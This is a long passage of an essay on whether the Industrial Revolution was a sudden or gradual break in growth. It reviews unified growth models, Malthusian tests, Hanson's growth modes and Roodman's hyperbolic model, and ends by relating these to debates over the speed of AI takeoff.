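The statistician would probably have noticed the change between 1846 and 1854 with the larger shocks, and between 1835 and 1840 with the smaller ones. He could have noticed it sooner if he had known exactly what income would have been on the old path. A real observer would have taken longer, because he had no GDP figures and would not have known to start from 1822.

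### What follows from the silence

In this example, growth changes in a single day, but the change still takes between one and three decades to show. People in the 1820s would have been just as unable to see a change spread over fifty years, so their failure to notice faster growth is not evidence that it came gradually.

Nobody at the time reported a sudden jump in income, which limits how large the change can have been. If income per head had started to grow by 7% a year, fast enough to double in a decade, it would have been about 20% above its old path after three years. That is nearly three times the change in an ordinary good or bad year, and people would have felt it in their wages or profits even without statistics. The lack of such reports fits the modern estimates and rules out a sudden surge in average income.

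What people did report is more useful, if we consider what they could see. Colquhoun's astonishment is good evidence that some industries had been transformed within thirty years, and the output figures for cotton support this. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo were predicting where growth would end, so their writings are little evidence of how fast it was changing in their own time.

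## Growth theories with an intermediate stage

Malthus's theory fits much of English history before 1600, but if it had stayed true, income per head could never have begun a lasting rise. Since the 1990s, economists have built models in which a Malthusian economy eventually starts to grow without an outside trigger. Several include a middle stage in which population and income per head rise together. If Britain passed through such a stage, growth in total output could have sped up well before most people became noticeably richer.

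### How more people could lead to smaller families

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, set out one of the most prominent of these models. Economists call the approach unified growth theory, because the same equations have to cover both the stagnant centuries and the modern ones. It starts from a fixed amount of land:

output per worker = *h*^*a* × (*A* × *X* ÷ *L*)^(1 − *a*)

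Here *h* is the skill of the average worker, *A* is the level of technology, *X* is land, *L* is the number of workers, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If the number of workers doubles and nothing else changes, each has half as much land, and output per worker falls by about 24% when *a* is 0.6. If technology also doubles, output per worker stays the same.

Technology improves faster when there are more people and when they have more schooling:

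growth of technology = *g*(schooling, *L*)

A larger population has more new ideas and spreads them faster. Even if nobody goes to school, technology improves a little in each generation and the population slowly grows, so technology improves slightly faster in the next.

Parents decide how many children to have and how much schooling to give them, and both take time they could spend earning. Suppose an adult needs goods worth 100 to live and would ideally spend a fifth of their time on children. Raising a child without schooling takes a tenth of an adult's time, and schooling the child takes another tenth. In the model, each child has one parent, so one child per adult keeps the population steady.

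| Full-time earnings | Time left for children | Schooling | Children per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 10% | No | 1 |
| 125 | 20% | No | 2 |
| 250 | 20% | No | 2 |
| 250 | 20% | Yes | 1 |

In the first row, the adult has to work 90% of the time just to earn 100. Slightly higher earnings leave time for a second child, but increases beyond 125 don't change family size.

However much they earn, these parents choose schooling only when technology is advancing faster than a certain rate. Galor and Weil take this link between schooling and technological change from the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents if farming methods never change, but when methods do change, the parents' knowledge goes out of date and schooling helps children to judge the new ones.

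These choices produce three regimes. In the Malthusian regime, technology improves slowly and population growth absorbs the gains, so income per head stays roughly constant. In the post-Malthusian regime, technology improves fast enough for income per head to rise, and parents use part of the gain to have more children. In the modern growth regime, schooling has become so valuable that parents have fewer children and educate them more, and most of the growth in output raises income per head.

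The economy leaves the first regime when its population crosses a threshold. While the population is small, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile, and the lack of schooling keeps progress slow. Past the threshold, progress is fast enough to justify some schooling even though nobody has had any before. Schooling then speeds up progress, which makes schooling even more valuable. Population growth can therefore be smooth for thousands of years and still lead to a change of regime.

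Galor and Weil specify whether each relationship rises or falls and how it curves, but they put no numbers on most of them, so their equations are compatible with either a slow or a sudden change. They describe Europe's escape from the Malthusian trap as slow, and a few pages later ask how to explain the "sudden spurt in growth rates".

### The post-Malthusian regime in western Europe

Galor and Weil define the post-Malthusian regime by events rather than by dates. It begins when technical progress speeds up and ends with the demographic transition, a lasting fall in birth rates. Their figures suggest it lasted from roughly 1700 to the 1870s in western Europe. Total output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% between 1700 and 1820. Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. In *Fertility and Growth*, Galor (2012) likewise dates the demographic transition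 from the end of the nineteenth century.

The starting date is much less clear than the end. Population growth accounted for about two-thirds of output growth both before and after 1700, leaving income per head to grow by 0.1% a year before that date and 0.2% after it. Although the rate doubled, it rose by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the figures are very rough.

In the United Kingdom, total output grew by about 1.1% a year in the 120 years after 1700, and population by 0.7%. If output grows by 1% a year and population by 0.7%, income per head grows by about 0.3%. After a century at these rates, the economy is 2.7 times as large and has twice as many people, but the average person is only 35% richer. The country would be transformed, although someone living there could easily miss the rise in income.

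Families changed in the way the theory requires. Life expectancy at birth had reached 40 in both countries by the 1840s, up from 33 in England and 25 in France a century earlier. Better-fed people lived longer, and higher incomes encouraged more of them to marry. But yearly births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 in England later fell, from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Schooling had begun to rise before this decline. People born in England and Wales in 1801–05 received an average of 2.3 years, compared with 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born around 1900.

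The schooling figures fit the end of the regime better than its beginning. In the 1810s, decades after cotton output sped up, children starting work in the mills had spent little time in a classroom. Galor and Weil accept that parts of the Industrial Revolution eventually reduced the need for skill. They argue only that new methods raise the value of education while people are still adapting to them. That may be true, but it makes schooling a weak explanation of why growth sped up in the late eighteenth century.

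The middle stage helps explain why, in the national figures, growth in total output turned upwards in the early 1780s, about forty years before growth in GDP per head. This order is expected in a post-Malthusian economy because extra people absorb much of the early gain. Based on the population figures Crafts uses and the trend in GDP per head, population growth accounted for 57% of output growth in 1700–1770 and 81% in 1770–1820. For western Europe as a whole, Galor and Weil put its share at only 40% in 1820–1870.

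### A technology that waits until it pays

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, a paper they published in its final form in 2002, leave out schooling and offer a simpler way for growth to begin. Their economy can make the same good in two ways:

with land: output = *A*₁ × capital^0.1 × labour^0.6 × land^0.3

without land: output = *A*₂ × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

They describe the first as a family farm and the second as a factory. Doubling the labour and capital on farms raises farm output by only 62%, because the amount of land is fixed. Doubling them in factories doubles output. (The "Solow" of the title is Robert Solow, whose model of modern growth has no land in it.)

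Both methods are available from the beginning, but nobody builds a factory until it can cover its costs:

*A*₂ > (*r* ÷ 0.4)^0.4 × (*w* ÷ 0.6)^0.6

Here *w* is the wage and *r* is the cost of renting capital. In a Malthusian economy both are roughly constant, so the threshold on the right stays roughly constant while *A*₂ keeps rising, and factories eventually become profitable.

Hansen and Prescott assume that factory technology improves by 52% in every 35-year generation, or about 1.2% a year, even before anyone uses it. If it starts at a tenth of the level needed to break even, the first factories open after 193 years. Within three generations of that, farms use less than 1% of the country's labour and capital. Income per head, which had been flat, eventually doubles every 35 years. In this model, steady improvement in technology leads to a switch that takes about a century, after several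 centuries without growth in living standards. The date when growth appears would then be a poor guide to when the underlying progress began.

The model also implies that land becomes less important, as Bouscasse and colleagues find for England after 1760. Hansen and Prescott's evidence comes from the United States, where the value of farmland fell from 88% of annual GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

In the model, technological progress does not depend on use, so steam power would have improved just as fast if no mine had ever bought an engine. It is harder to believe that a technology could improve for two centuries without anyone using it. Engineers and mill owners learned largely by building and running machines, and coal mines were using Newcomen's engine long before steam could compete with a waterwheel.

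### Choosing the date in advance

In *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020) applied the same model to England between 1245 and 1845. For farm technology they used Clark's productivity series, which has large unexplained swings. No historical series exists for factory technology, so they constructed one that makes factories profitable for the first time in 1745.

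That choice sets the date of the Industrial Revolution before the calculation starts. Hansen and colleagues then checked whether the date also depends on the farm data. In Clark's series, farm productivity falls sharply after the mid-fifteenth century. When they replaced the fall with slow, steady growth, factories still became profitable in 1745. In the model, more productive farms fed more people and wages drifted back to their old level, so factories needed the same productivity as before to be profitable. This is a good test of whether errors in the farm data affect the date, but it can't show that factories would have become profitable in 1745 rather than 1645 or 1845, because that depends on the factory productivity series they made up.

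Hansen and colleagues also dropped the assumption of steady progress. In their version, factory technology improves by 10% every 25 years until 1870, or about 0.4% a year, and by 27% every 25 years from 1895. They chose the lower rate so that population growth would not start to fall before 1870. The switch to factories is also slower. Factories use 12% of labour in 1745 and pass 95% only in 1895, so the switch takes 150 years to get nearly as far as it did in about 105 years in the original version. Both versions follow from the same theory, and the slower assumed progress is probably the main reason for the difference.

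Their simulated population also grows too slowly, especially after 1750. This is an awkward failure for a model of this period, because rapid population growth distinguishes the post-Malthusian stage.

*On the Transition to Modern Growth*, a working paper with a similar pair of technologies, treats the land-using method as farming and works backwards from twentieth-century farm employment to estimate when the transition began. Using these data leaves less freedom to choose a date. England is a difficult case for this approach because men left farming quickly in the seventeenth century and then hardly at all for another hundred years. A smooth curve drawn back from the twentieth century would miss both the fast decline and the pause that followed.

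### The fastest population growth Britain could bear

Tepper and Borowiecki (2015), in *Accounting for breakout in Britain*, argue that the slow growth Crafts and Harley found is compatible with a rapid and dramatic change in the kind of economy Britain had. To show this, they calculate how fast the population could have grown in each period without making people poorer.

In the simplest case, income per head grows at the rate of TFP growth minus land's share of income multiplied by population growth. Income per head stays constant if population grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by land's share. Adding capital and improvements in usable land gives:

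fastest bearable population growth = (TFP growth + capital's share × growth of capital per worker) ÷ land's share + growth of usable land

For 1830–60 the limit is (0.88 + 0.39 × 1.30) ÷ 0.11 + 0.53, or about 13% a year. Once the limit exceeds the fastest population growth people would ever choose, about 1.5% by Tepper and Borowiecki's figures, the economy leaves the Malthusian regime and every further gain makes people richer.

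The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The third follows from their figures for capital, and the last from the other three.

| Period | Fastest bearable population growth, % a year | Land's share of income | Actual population growth, % a year | Growth of income per head, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 1.94 | 23% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1760–80 | 0.51 | 22% | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| 1780–1800 | 2.83 | 19% | 1.04 | 0.34 |
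| 1800–30 | 4.31 | 16% | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| 1830–60 | 13.19 | 11% | 1.18 | 1.32 |

Between 1700–60 and 1800–30, the limit more than doubled, while growth in income per head rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Tepper and Borowiecki reconcile a sharp break with slow acceleration by arguing that Britain had become able to support almost any number of extra people while average income was still growing slowly.

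The idea is useful, but the measure exaggerates how sudden the change was. It equals growth in income per head divided by land's share, plus population growth, so it gets ever larger as land's share shrinks. If income per head grew by 1.32% a year and land's share were 1%, the limit on population growth would be above 130% a year, which no human population could reach. Once the limit is well above 1.5%, it makes no practical difference whether it is 4% or 13%.

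The date of the break is also uncertain. The limit was already above 1.5% in 1700–60, then fell below that level for twenty years. Tepper and Borowiecki link the fall to slow productivity growth, and perhaps to the Seven Years War and the American Revolution. They concede that without this dip, the figures could just as easily be seen as a smooth curve from 1600 onwards.

Their alternative estimates of land's share, based on Broadberry's figures, make the break around 1780 even smaller. The estimates are 14% for 1700–60 and 15% for 1780–1800. With the same growth in income and population, the limit is about 3.0% in the first period and 3.3% in the second. The limit still rises sharply to 13% after 1830, but growth in GDP per head had already sped up by then.

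Coal plays a small part in their account, adding only about half a percentage point to the limit in 1830–60. This estimate depends on how they convert coal into land. They use prices, which make an acre of woodland worth 7.6 tons of coal a year. Measured by energy, an acre is worth only 0.38 tons, so each ton of coal replaces twenty times as much land. Wrigley, who thought coal freed Britain from the limits of an organic economy, would have reason to prefer the energy measure. Even so, Tepper and Borowiecki find that coal alone could have ended the Malthusian regime only on the highest estimates, and not before the mid-nineteenth century.

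### Did English wages and population behave as Malthus expected?

Malthus's theory predicts that a larger population lowers wages and that lower wages slow population growth. Economists can test both links. The second works through what he called the positive check, meaning more deaths, and the preventive check, meaning fewer or later marriages and so fewer births.

Crafts and Mills (2009), in *From Malthus to Solow*, tested these links on Clark's real wage series. They found that wages kept returning to a stable level until the end of the eighteenth century, as in a Malthusian economy. But they found no positive check, and the preventive check broke down in the mid-seventeenth century. So for about 150 years, English wages behaved as Malthus expected without the checks that should have held them down. Tepper and Borowiecki's suggested explanation is that after 1645 the economy could support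 population growth close to the fastest rate people chose, so the pull back towards the old wage was very weak.

Møller and Sharp (2008), in *Malthus in Cointegration Space*, studied England from 1560 to 1760 with a method for finding stable relationships between series that each drift over time. Higher incomes clearly led to more marriages, but a larger population had a negligible effect on income. This pattern, in which income affects population with little effect in the other direction, is close to what Galor and Weil mean by a post-Malthusian regime, but it begins well over a century earlier than Galor and Weil's growth figures suggest.

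In both studies, the full Malthusian mechanism had failed before the first cotton mills, but they differ on which part failed. The preventive check disappears around 1650 in one and remains strong until 1760 in the other. Bouscasse and colleagues also disagree with Møller and Sharp about wages. They estimate that wages fell 0.7% for every 1% more workers, while Møller and Sharp find almost no effect. Some of that gap could reflect a real change, if land mattered less in 1700 than in 1350, but coal and better farming can't easily explain such a large drop.

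Most estimates for England suggest that the mechanism was slow. Economists measure its speed by the half-life of a shock, the time the economy needs to undo half of a sudden change in population. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that before the Industrial Revolution the half-life was over 100 years. They cite estimates of 107 years by Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson and 431 years by Crafts and Mills. A century after a plague, 52% of the population loss would remain if the half-life were 107 years, and 85% if it were 431 years.

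Hansen and Prescott assume that when living standards double, population growth rises from 0.3% to 2% a year, an increase of 1.7 percentage points. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate an increase of only 0.3 to 0.6 points for England. If the response was that weak, modest technical progress could have kept incomes well above their old level for centuries while the economy remained Malthusian. A rise in income in the seventeenth century therefore does not by itself show that the Malthusian economy had ended.

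### Why the middle stage has no fixed length

Rostow's critics complained that his stages were too loosely defined to test. The newer models are more precise, because each regime follows from equations and ends for a stated reason, but they don't specify when it ends. In Galor and Weil's model, the middle stage lasts until schooling reduces family size by more than higher earnings increase it. How long that takes depends on what schooling costs, how parents respond and how education affects technology, and nobody has measured these for eighteenth-century Britain.

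Hansen and Prescott don't explain why the stage ends. They took the rise and fall of population growth in their model from data on several regions of the world, and they say that their theory doesn't explain why population growth eventually slows.

Neither Galor and Weil's model nor Hansen and Prescott's explains why Britain came first. In Galor and Weil's model, as in an earlier one by Michael Kremer, a larger population brings faster progress, but Tepper and Borowiecki point out that France and China had far more people than Britain. Hansen and Prescott suggest that policies and institutions may have kept factory technology less productive in China than in England, but their model doesn't include these factors.

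The stage may also differ in length elsewhere. Galor and Weil warn that their model doesn't fully apply to countries developing today, which can import technology instead of waiting for their own population to produce it. These countries have also imported medicine, so their populations have grown faster than Europe's ever did, at incomes that would have been low even in nineteenth-century Europe.

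## Measuring the transition in doublings of world output

An economy that doubles every thousand years grows by about 7% in a century. If its growth rate rises to a new level over a hundred years, the change is slow by the calendar, since hardly anyone alive at the start will see the end. But by the economy's own standard it is quick, because output would normally have grown by less than a tenth in that time. To compare transitions from different eras, it helps to measure them in doublings:

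length in doublings = years the transition took ÷ years the economy previously needed to double

Measuring time in doublings of world output suits theories in which growth depends more on how many ideas people have accumulated than on how many years have passed. It is less useful for studying how people experienced a change, because a weaver's working life lasted about forty years no matter how slowly the economy grew.

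### Britain's transition in doublings

On Crafts and Mills's figures, British total GDP grew by 0.60% a year until 1781, fast enough to double in about 116 years. The growth rate then took 76 years to rise to its peak in 1857, or about two-thirds of that doubling time. The table shows how this ratio changes with the starting date and the measure, with 1857 as the end date.

| Measure | Start | Years to 1857 | Earlier growth, % a year | Earlier doubling time | Length in doublings |
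|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | 1781 | 76 | 0.60 | 116 years | 0.7 |
| Total GDP | 1760 | 97 | 0.60 | 116 years | 0.8 |
| Total GDP | 1600 | 257 | 0.60 | 116 years | 2.2 |
| GDP per head | 1781 | 76 | 0.27 | 257 years | 0.3 |
| GDP per head | 1663 | 194 | 0.03 | about 2,300 years | 0.1 |

An earlier start makes the transition longer in doublings of total GDP, but shorter in doublings of GDP per head, where starting in 1663 means comparing the transition with an economy that was hardly growing. The last row is weak evidence because the earlier growth rate could have been zero, which would make the doubling time infinite and any transition instantaneous by comparison. Total GDP is a safer basis because it was clearly growing before 1781.

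All these lengths use the old doubling time. At that pace, the 76 years from 1781 to 1857 amount to two-thirds of a doubling, but British GDP doubled about twice in that period because growth was speeding up.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper by the economist Robin Hanson (1998, revised May 2000), compares industrialization with the much earlier move from hunting to farming. It treats world output since two million BC as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. Most of its 54 data points came from the economist Brad De Long, who had combined old population estimates with a rule for guessing income per head from the rate of population growth.

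Hanson first tried adding exponential curves together. Three curves fitted badly, so he needed a fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and industry. He couldn't connect it to any particular kind of economy. It seemed to be there only because a simple sum turns too quickly from one growth rate to the next. He therefore tried a formula that lets the speed of the turn vary:

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

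Here *x* is the old mode, *y* is the new one, and *a* sets how sharp the transition is. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. If *x* and *y* are both 1, the total is 2 when *a* is 1. It falls to 1.33 when *a* is 2.4, as if the two modes interfered with each other, and rises to 4 when *a* is 0.5, as if they helped each other.

The growth rate of output is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is:

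weight = *y*^*a* ÷ (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)

If *a* is large, this weight goes from nearly zero to nearly one soon after *y* overtakes *x*, so growth changes abruptly. If *a* is close to zero, *y* must become vastly larger than *x* before its weight approaches one. With a simple sum (*a* = 1), *y* must grow 81-fold relative to *x* for its weight to rise from 10% to 90%. With *a* at 2.4, about sixfold growth is enough.

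Hanson's best fit starts with a hunting mode in which world output doubles every 224,000 years. The table gives his values for the two later modes, and the last two columns follow from them.

| New mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the old mode | *a* | Time for its weight to rise from 10% to 90% | The same in doublings of the old mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 | 2,400 years | 0.01 |
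| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 | 430 years | 0.5 |

The industrial transition was more than five times as fast as the farming one in calendar years, but it took over forty times as long when measured in doublings of the economy that preceded each. Hanson calls it smoother in this second sense. He suggests that farming replaced hunting sharply because both needed the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology often improved farming.

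In the abstract of the paper's December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) again describes the Industrial Revolution as a smoother change than the move to farming, because industry complemented farming while farming replaced hunting. He now expects output in a possible next growth mode to double in days, rather than weeks as in the May version. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he still gives industry a doubling time of about six years, so the basic fit seems to have changed little.

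### Why industry takes over only in 2020

In this model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, which is odd because Arkwright's first mill at Cromford came about 250 years earlier. Hanson accepts that the date makes little sense if the modes are literally farming and industry, because much of today's non-farm economy would have to belong to the farming mode. The modes also can't be two sectors that add up to the economy, because with *a* at 0.094, total output at the crossover is about 1,600 times as large as either mode alone. It is safer to treat them as a way of drawing a very gradual bend in the growth curve.

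Part of the gradualness probably comes from adding together regions that industrialized at different times. Britain went first, followed by much of western Europe and North America, then Japan, and later China and India. Even if each country had switched overnight, growth in world output would have risen over about two centuries, and a formula that allows only one transition would fit all of those switches as a single long one.

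But staggered starts can't be the whole explanation. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11% a year, while British growth in the nineteenth century peaked at about 2.3%. If Hanson's figure describes growth in a fully industrialized economy, Britain, the first country to industrialize, was still far below that rate a century after it started.

The fit is also less secure than a value like 0.094 suggests. Hanson prefers the CES version, which has an average error of 1.7%, but his sum of four curves has the same number of adjustable values and an average error of 1.8%. In the sum, the unexplained mode takes over in 1730 and industry in 1903. Hanson also refitted both versions using only data up to 1900, which moved industry's takeover in the CES version from 2020 to 2060. World output actually grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The refitted sum predicted 35-fold growth, and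 the refitted CES version predicted 22-fold.

The evidence that the farming transition was sharp is even weaker. Hanson had only two estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, and one of them put the human population at half a million in about 750,000 BC. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, found an apparent error in the source of that number. Multiplying the area and population density given in the source produces 9.65 million people, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC. If the population was that large, farming did not break from a period of steady growth under hunting.

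David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also objects to the theory behind the curves. In Hanson's equations, growth depends on the date rather than the state of the economy. Taken literally, the equations imply that an industrial mode already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice.

Hanson offers a more plausible version, in which a new growth mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. He also looked for something that grew at an industrial pace before world output did, and found scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He thinks this is only weak evidence that science caused the transition.

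### One long acceleration

Michael Kremer offered a different account in 1993, in which growth had been speeding up for most of human history. As in Galor and Weil's later model, more people bring faster progress, which then supports more people, so growth rises with the size of the population, or of the economy:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever *y* does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next two take 500 and 250, and *y* reaches infinity after 2,000 years. Whenever *B* is above 0, *y* reaches infinity at a finite date, a pattern known as hyperbolic growth. The equation can't hold forever,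 but it may describe the past.

Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22 from population figures that ended in 1960. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from world output between 10,000 BC and 2019. At Roodman's estimate, the growth rate rises by 46% each time output doubles. Acceleration is then steady when measured in doublings, and industrialization may be only the part that happened quickly enough for people to notice.

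Britain on its own doesn't follow this rule well. Its GDP doubled more than two and a half times between 1477 and 1781, so growth should have been 2.7 times as fast by the end, but Crafts and Mills fit a single steady rate to the whole period. GDP then doubled about twice between 1781 and 1857, which should have roughly doubled the growth rate, but the rate nearly quadrupled. This is only mild evidence against Kremer, because his theory concerns everyone who shares ideas, and one country can fall behind such a trend and then catch up.

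Roodman's main addition was random shocks, which push output up or down at every moment in his model. Their effects can last because a larger economy grows faster, so one lucky century speeds up growth in those that follow. He ran the model forward many times from the world economy of 10,000 BC. In one run, growth exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it had not exploded by AD 5000. If the model is right, the date of the Industrial Revolution depended heavily on luck, even though some such acceleration was almost bound to happen.

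### How unusual was the nineteenth century?

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for a general audience, plots world output on a chart where the farming and industrial revolutions look like small ripples along a straight line. They look small in large part because of the horizontal axis, which shows the number of years before 2047, the median date at which output becomes infinite in his model, and gives equal space to each tenfold change in that number. The years from 1760 to 1830 take up less than 5% of the distance between 10,000 BC and 2019, so almost any change in those seventy years would look small.

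He also ran a much better test, in which he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for other dates, each time using only earlier data, and got 14 results in all. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included earlier fast growth.

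In discussing another researcher's work, Roodman gives the 1820 result on its own a *p*-value of about 0.1, short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The run of three is stronger evidence. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly and independently, and three in a row would land above the 90th percentile only about 1% of the time. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past, and that his model isn't flexible enough to accommodate an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

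The dates he could test are far apart, though. A high value in 1820 shows that output grew unusually fast at some point after 1700, but it doesn't help us choose between 1760, 1781 and 1800.

Since 1990 the errors have been in the opposite direction, with four low results in a row. Hanson's CES fit has a similar problem. It implies growth of about 5% a year and rising in 2000, but in Roodman's data world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

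### Are the ancient figures good enough?

Both accounts depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that most of these estimates are too unreliable to show whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The demographers Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose numbers Kremer and Roodman both use, admitted half-jokingly that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

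Different sources rarely disagree by more than 30%, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because authors have tended to copy and adjust one another's figures. Roodman uses error margins that widen from ±25% in 1700 to ±75% in AD 1 and ±100% in 10,000 BC.

Income is even harder to estimate than population. Roodman assumes $400 a head in 10,000 BC and fills gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, his world income per head drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death. To allow for better and more varied goods, De Long added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000, which raises growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. He made no such adjustment before 1800, so it adds to the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution in the series that Hanson used.

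Garfinkel fitted Kremer's type of equation to population data ending in 1700 and got an interval for *B* of about −0.2 to 0.5. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no acceleration before industrialization. He gives the result little weight because the data are poor. He concludes that growth certainly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off change explains this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

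Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments. He largely accepted the criticism of the data for AD 1 to 1500, and one of his calculations shows how much the evidence of acceleration depends on the population estimate for AD 1. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced about 13,000-fold growth. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and the population only doubled between then and 1500, that slower rate would have produced 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years. This is much easier to believe, so the evidence of acceleration mostly disappears.

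Christiano didn't think this favoured sudden jumps. He argued that without reliable data we fall back on whichever account was more plausible beforehand, and he found continuous but noisy acceleration simpler than two separate revolutions. A model with more parameters will also fit better even if it is wrong. Hanson's CES version has eight (three starting levels, three growth rates and two values of *a*), while Roodman's has four, including one for the size of the random shocks. Christiano added that a series of three exponentials fits the data after 1500 terribly. He thought people took it seriously mainly because they had always heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution, a tradition he considered no more reliable than the population figures.

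Garfinkel answered that the three kinds of economy do seem to have grown in different ways. Foragers moved around and couldn't accumulate much capital. Farmers grew richer as a group by clearing land and breeding better crops and animals, while industrial societies have fossil fuels and organized research. He also doubted that the years after 1500 can settle the matter, because a transition lasting a few centuries could produce the same curve as a long trend. Maize and potatoes from the Americas probably also caused a one-time rise in the Old World's population in that period.

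Christiano thought a long list of differences made a sudden change less likely, unless something caused them all to happen together. Garfinkel replied that they did happen at roughly the same time, whether or not anyone can explain why. That is a fair reply, but "roughly the same time" here means a few centuries, and a change spread over that long is hard to tell apart from a continuous one.

Roodman's reply was mostly about method. He pointed out that Garfinkel had often tested whether *B* equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above zero, since growth accelerates at any positive value. Garfinkel agreed. Roodman also argued that claiming one curve fits better means little without specifying the random errors precisely, because any curve fits if the errors can be anything. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes. His favourite part of Garfinkel's essay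 was its collection of radiocarbon studies, which suggest that farming brought separate bursts of population growth in different regions. Christiano distrusted those studies, and Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that they didn't help in choosing between the two accounts.

Garfinkel's criticism most weakens claims about the distant past, including Kremer's trend and Hanson's sharp farming transition. It weakens Roodman's finding about the nineteenth century less, because that finding depends more on output in 1700 and later. The figure for 1700 could still be wrong by a quarter, and if it is too low, some of the surprising growth by 1820 would disappear.

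### Doubling in *n* years without first doubling in 4*n*

Another test avoids fitting curves. Christiano had proposed calling an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The research group AI Impacts, in work led by Daniel Kokotajlo, applied the same idea to the past. It looked for any time when output doubled in *n* years without having already doubled within a period of 4*n* years or less.

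Kokotajlo found two apparent breaks of the rule, both long before industry. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 BC to 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It probably also broke the rule between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, although the records are very sparse. After that, output came closest to breaking the rule when it doubled in the 300 years after 1300. It hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years just before that, but only because it fell between 1100 and 1300. It had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

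Industrialization is not an exception, so by this test it was gradual. The result agrees with Hanson's ranking of the two transitions but does not independently support it, because most of the data again came from De Long. AI Impacts noted in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the result was temporarily wrong.

A larger problem is that the test can miss a sudden change if it is too small. Suppose British growth had jumped overnight in 1781 from 0.60% to 2.04% a year, its average rate from then until 1913. GDP would have gone from doubling every 116 years to doubling every 34. Because GDP would already have doubled within 136 years (four times 34), the jump would have counted as gradual. To fail the test, growth has to become more than four times as fast before output completes a doubling at some intermediate speed.

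AI Impacts hasn't reached a firm view of its own. In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), it lists the work of Hanson, Roodman and Garfinkel and adds a plot of world output against its doubling time, which it calls very crude. Industrialization falls almost exactly on the plot's trend line. This is compatible with Roodman's finding that the nineteenth century was unusual, because both axes are logarithmic. Doubling times have fallen from about 6,000 years to about 20, so an economy doubling twice as fast as the trend predicts would be off the line by only about an eighth of the chart's height.

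## The Industrial Revolution in arguments over continuous or discontinuous AI takeoff

People who disagree about AI takeoff are often arguing about both whether progress will be continuous, with each AI system only somewhat better than the last, and how fast it will be. A windfall that raises a country's income by 20% overnight is a discontinuity, even if growth then returns to 0.3% a year. British railway capital grew continuously in the 1830s and 1840s, yet it doubled about every three years.

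The usual labels, "slow" and "fast," don't distinguish a takeoff's speed from its continuity. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who classifies takeoffs only by how long they take: decades or centuries is slow, months or years is moderate, and minutes to days is fast. Christiano instead uses economic growth, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Industrialization counted as gradual by a similar test.

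This criterion is closer to a test of continuity, because it depends on whether the economy passes through an intermediate speed. But that intermediate speed is very high. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world today.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano explains that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, whereas people who expect a fast takeoff think they won't have.

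### A slow takeoff that lasts five years

One objection to the criterion is that AI could improve steadily and still have little economic effect until it is close to transforming the economy. The LessWrong forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes this case, in which technology moves slowly but GDP jumps.

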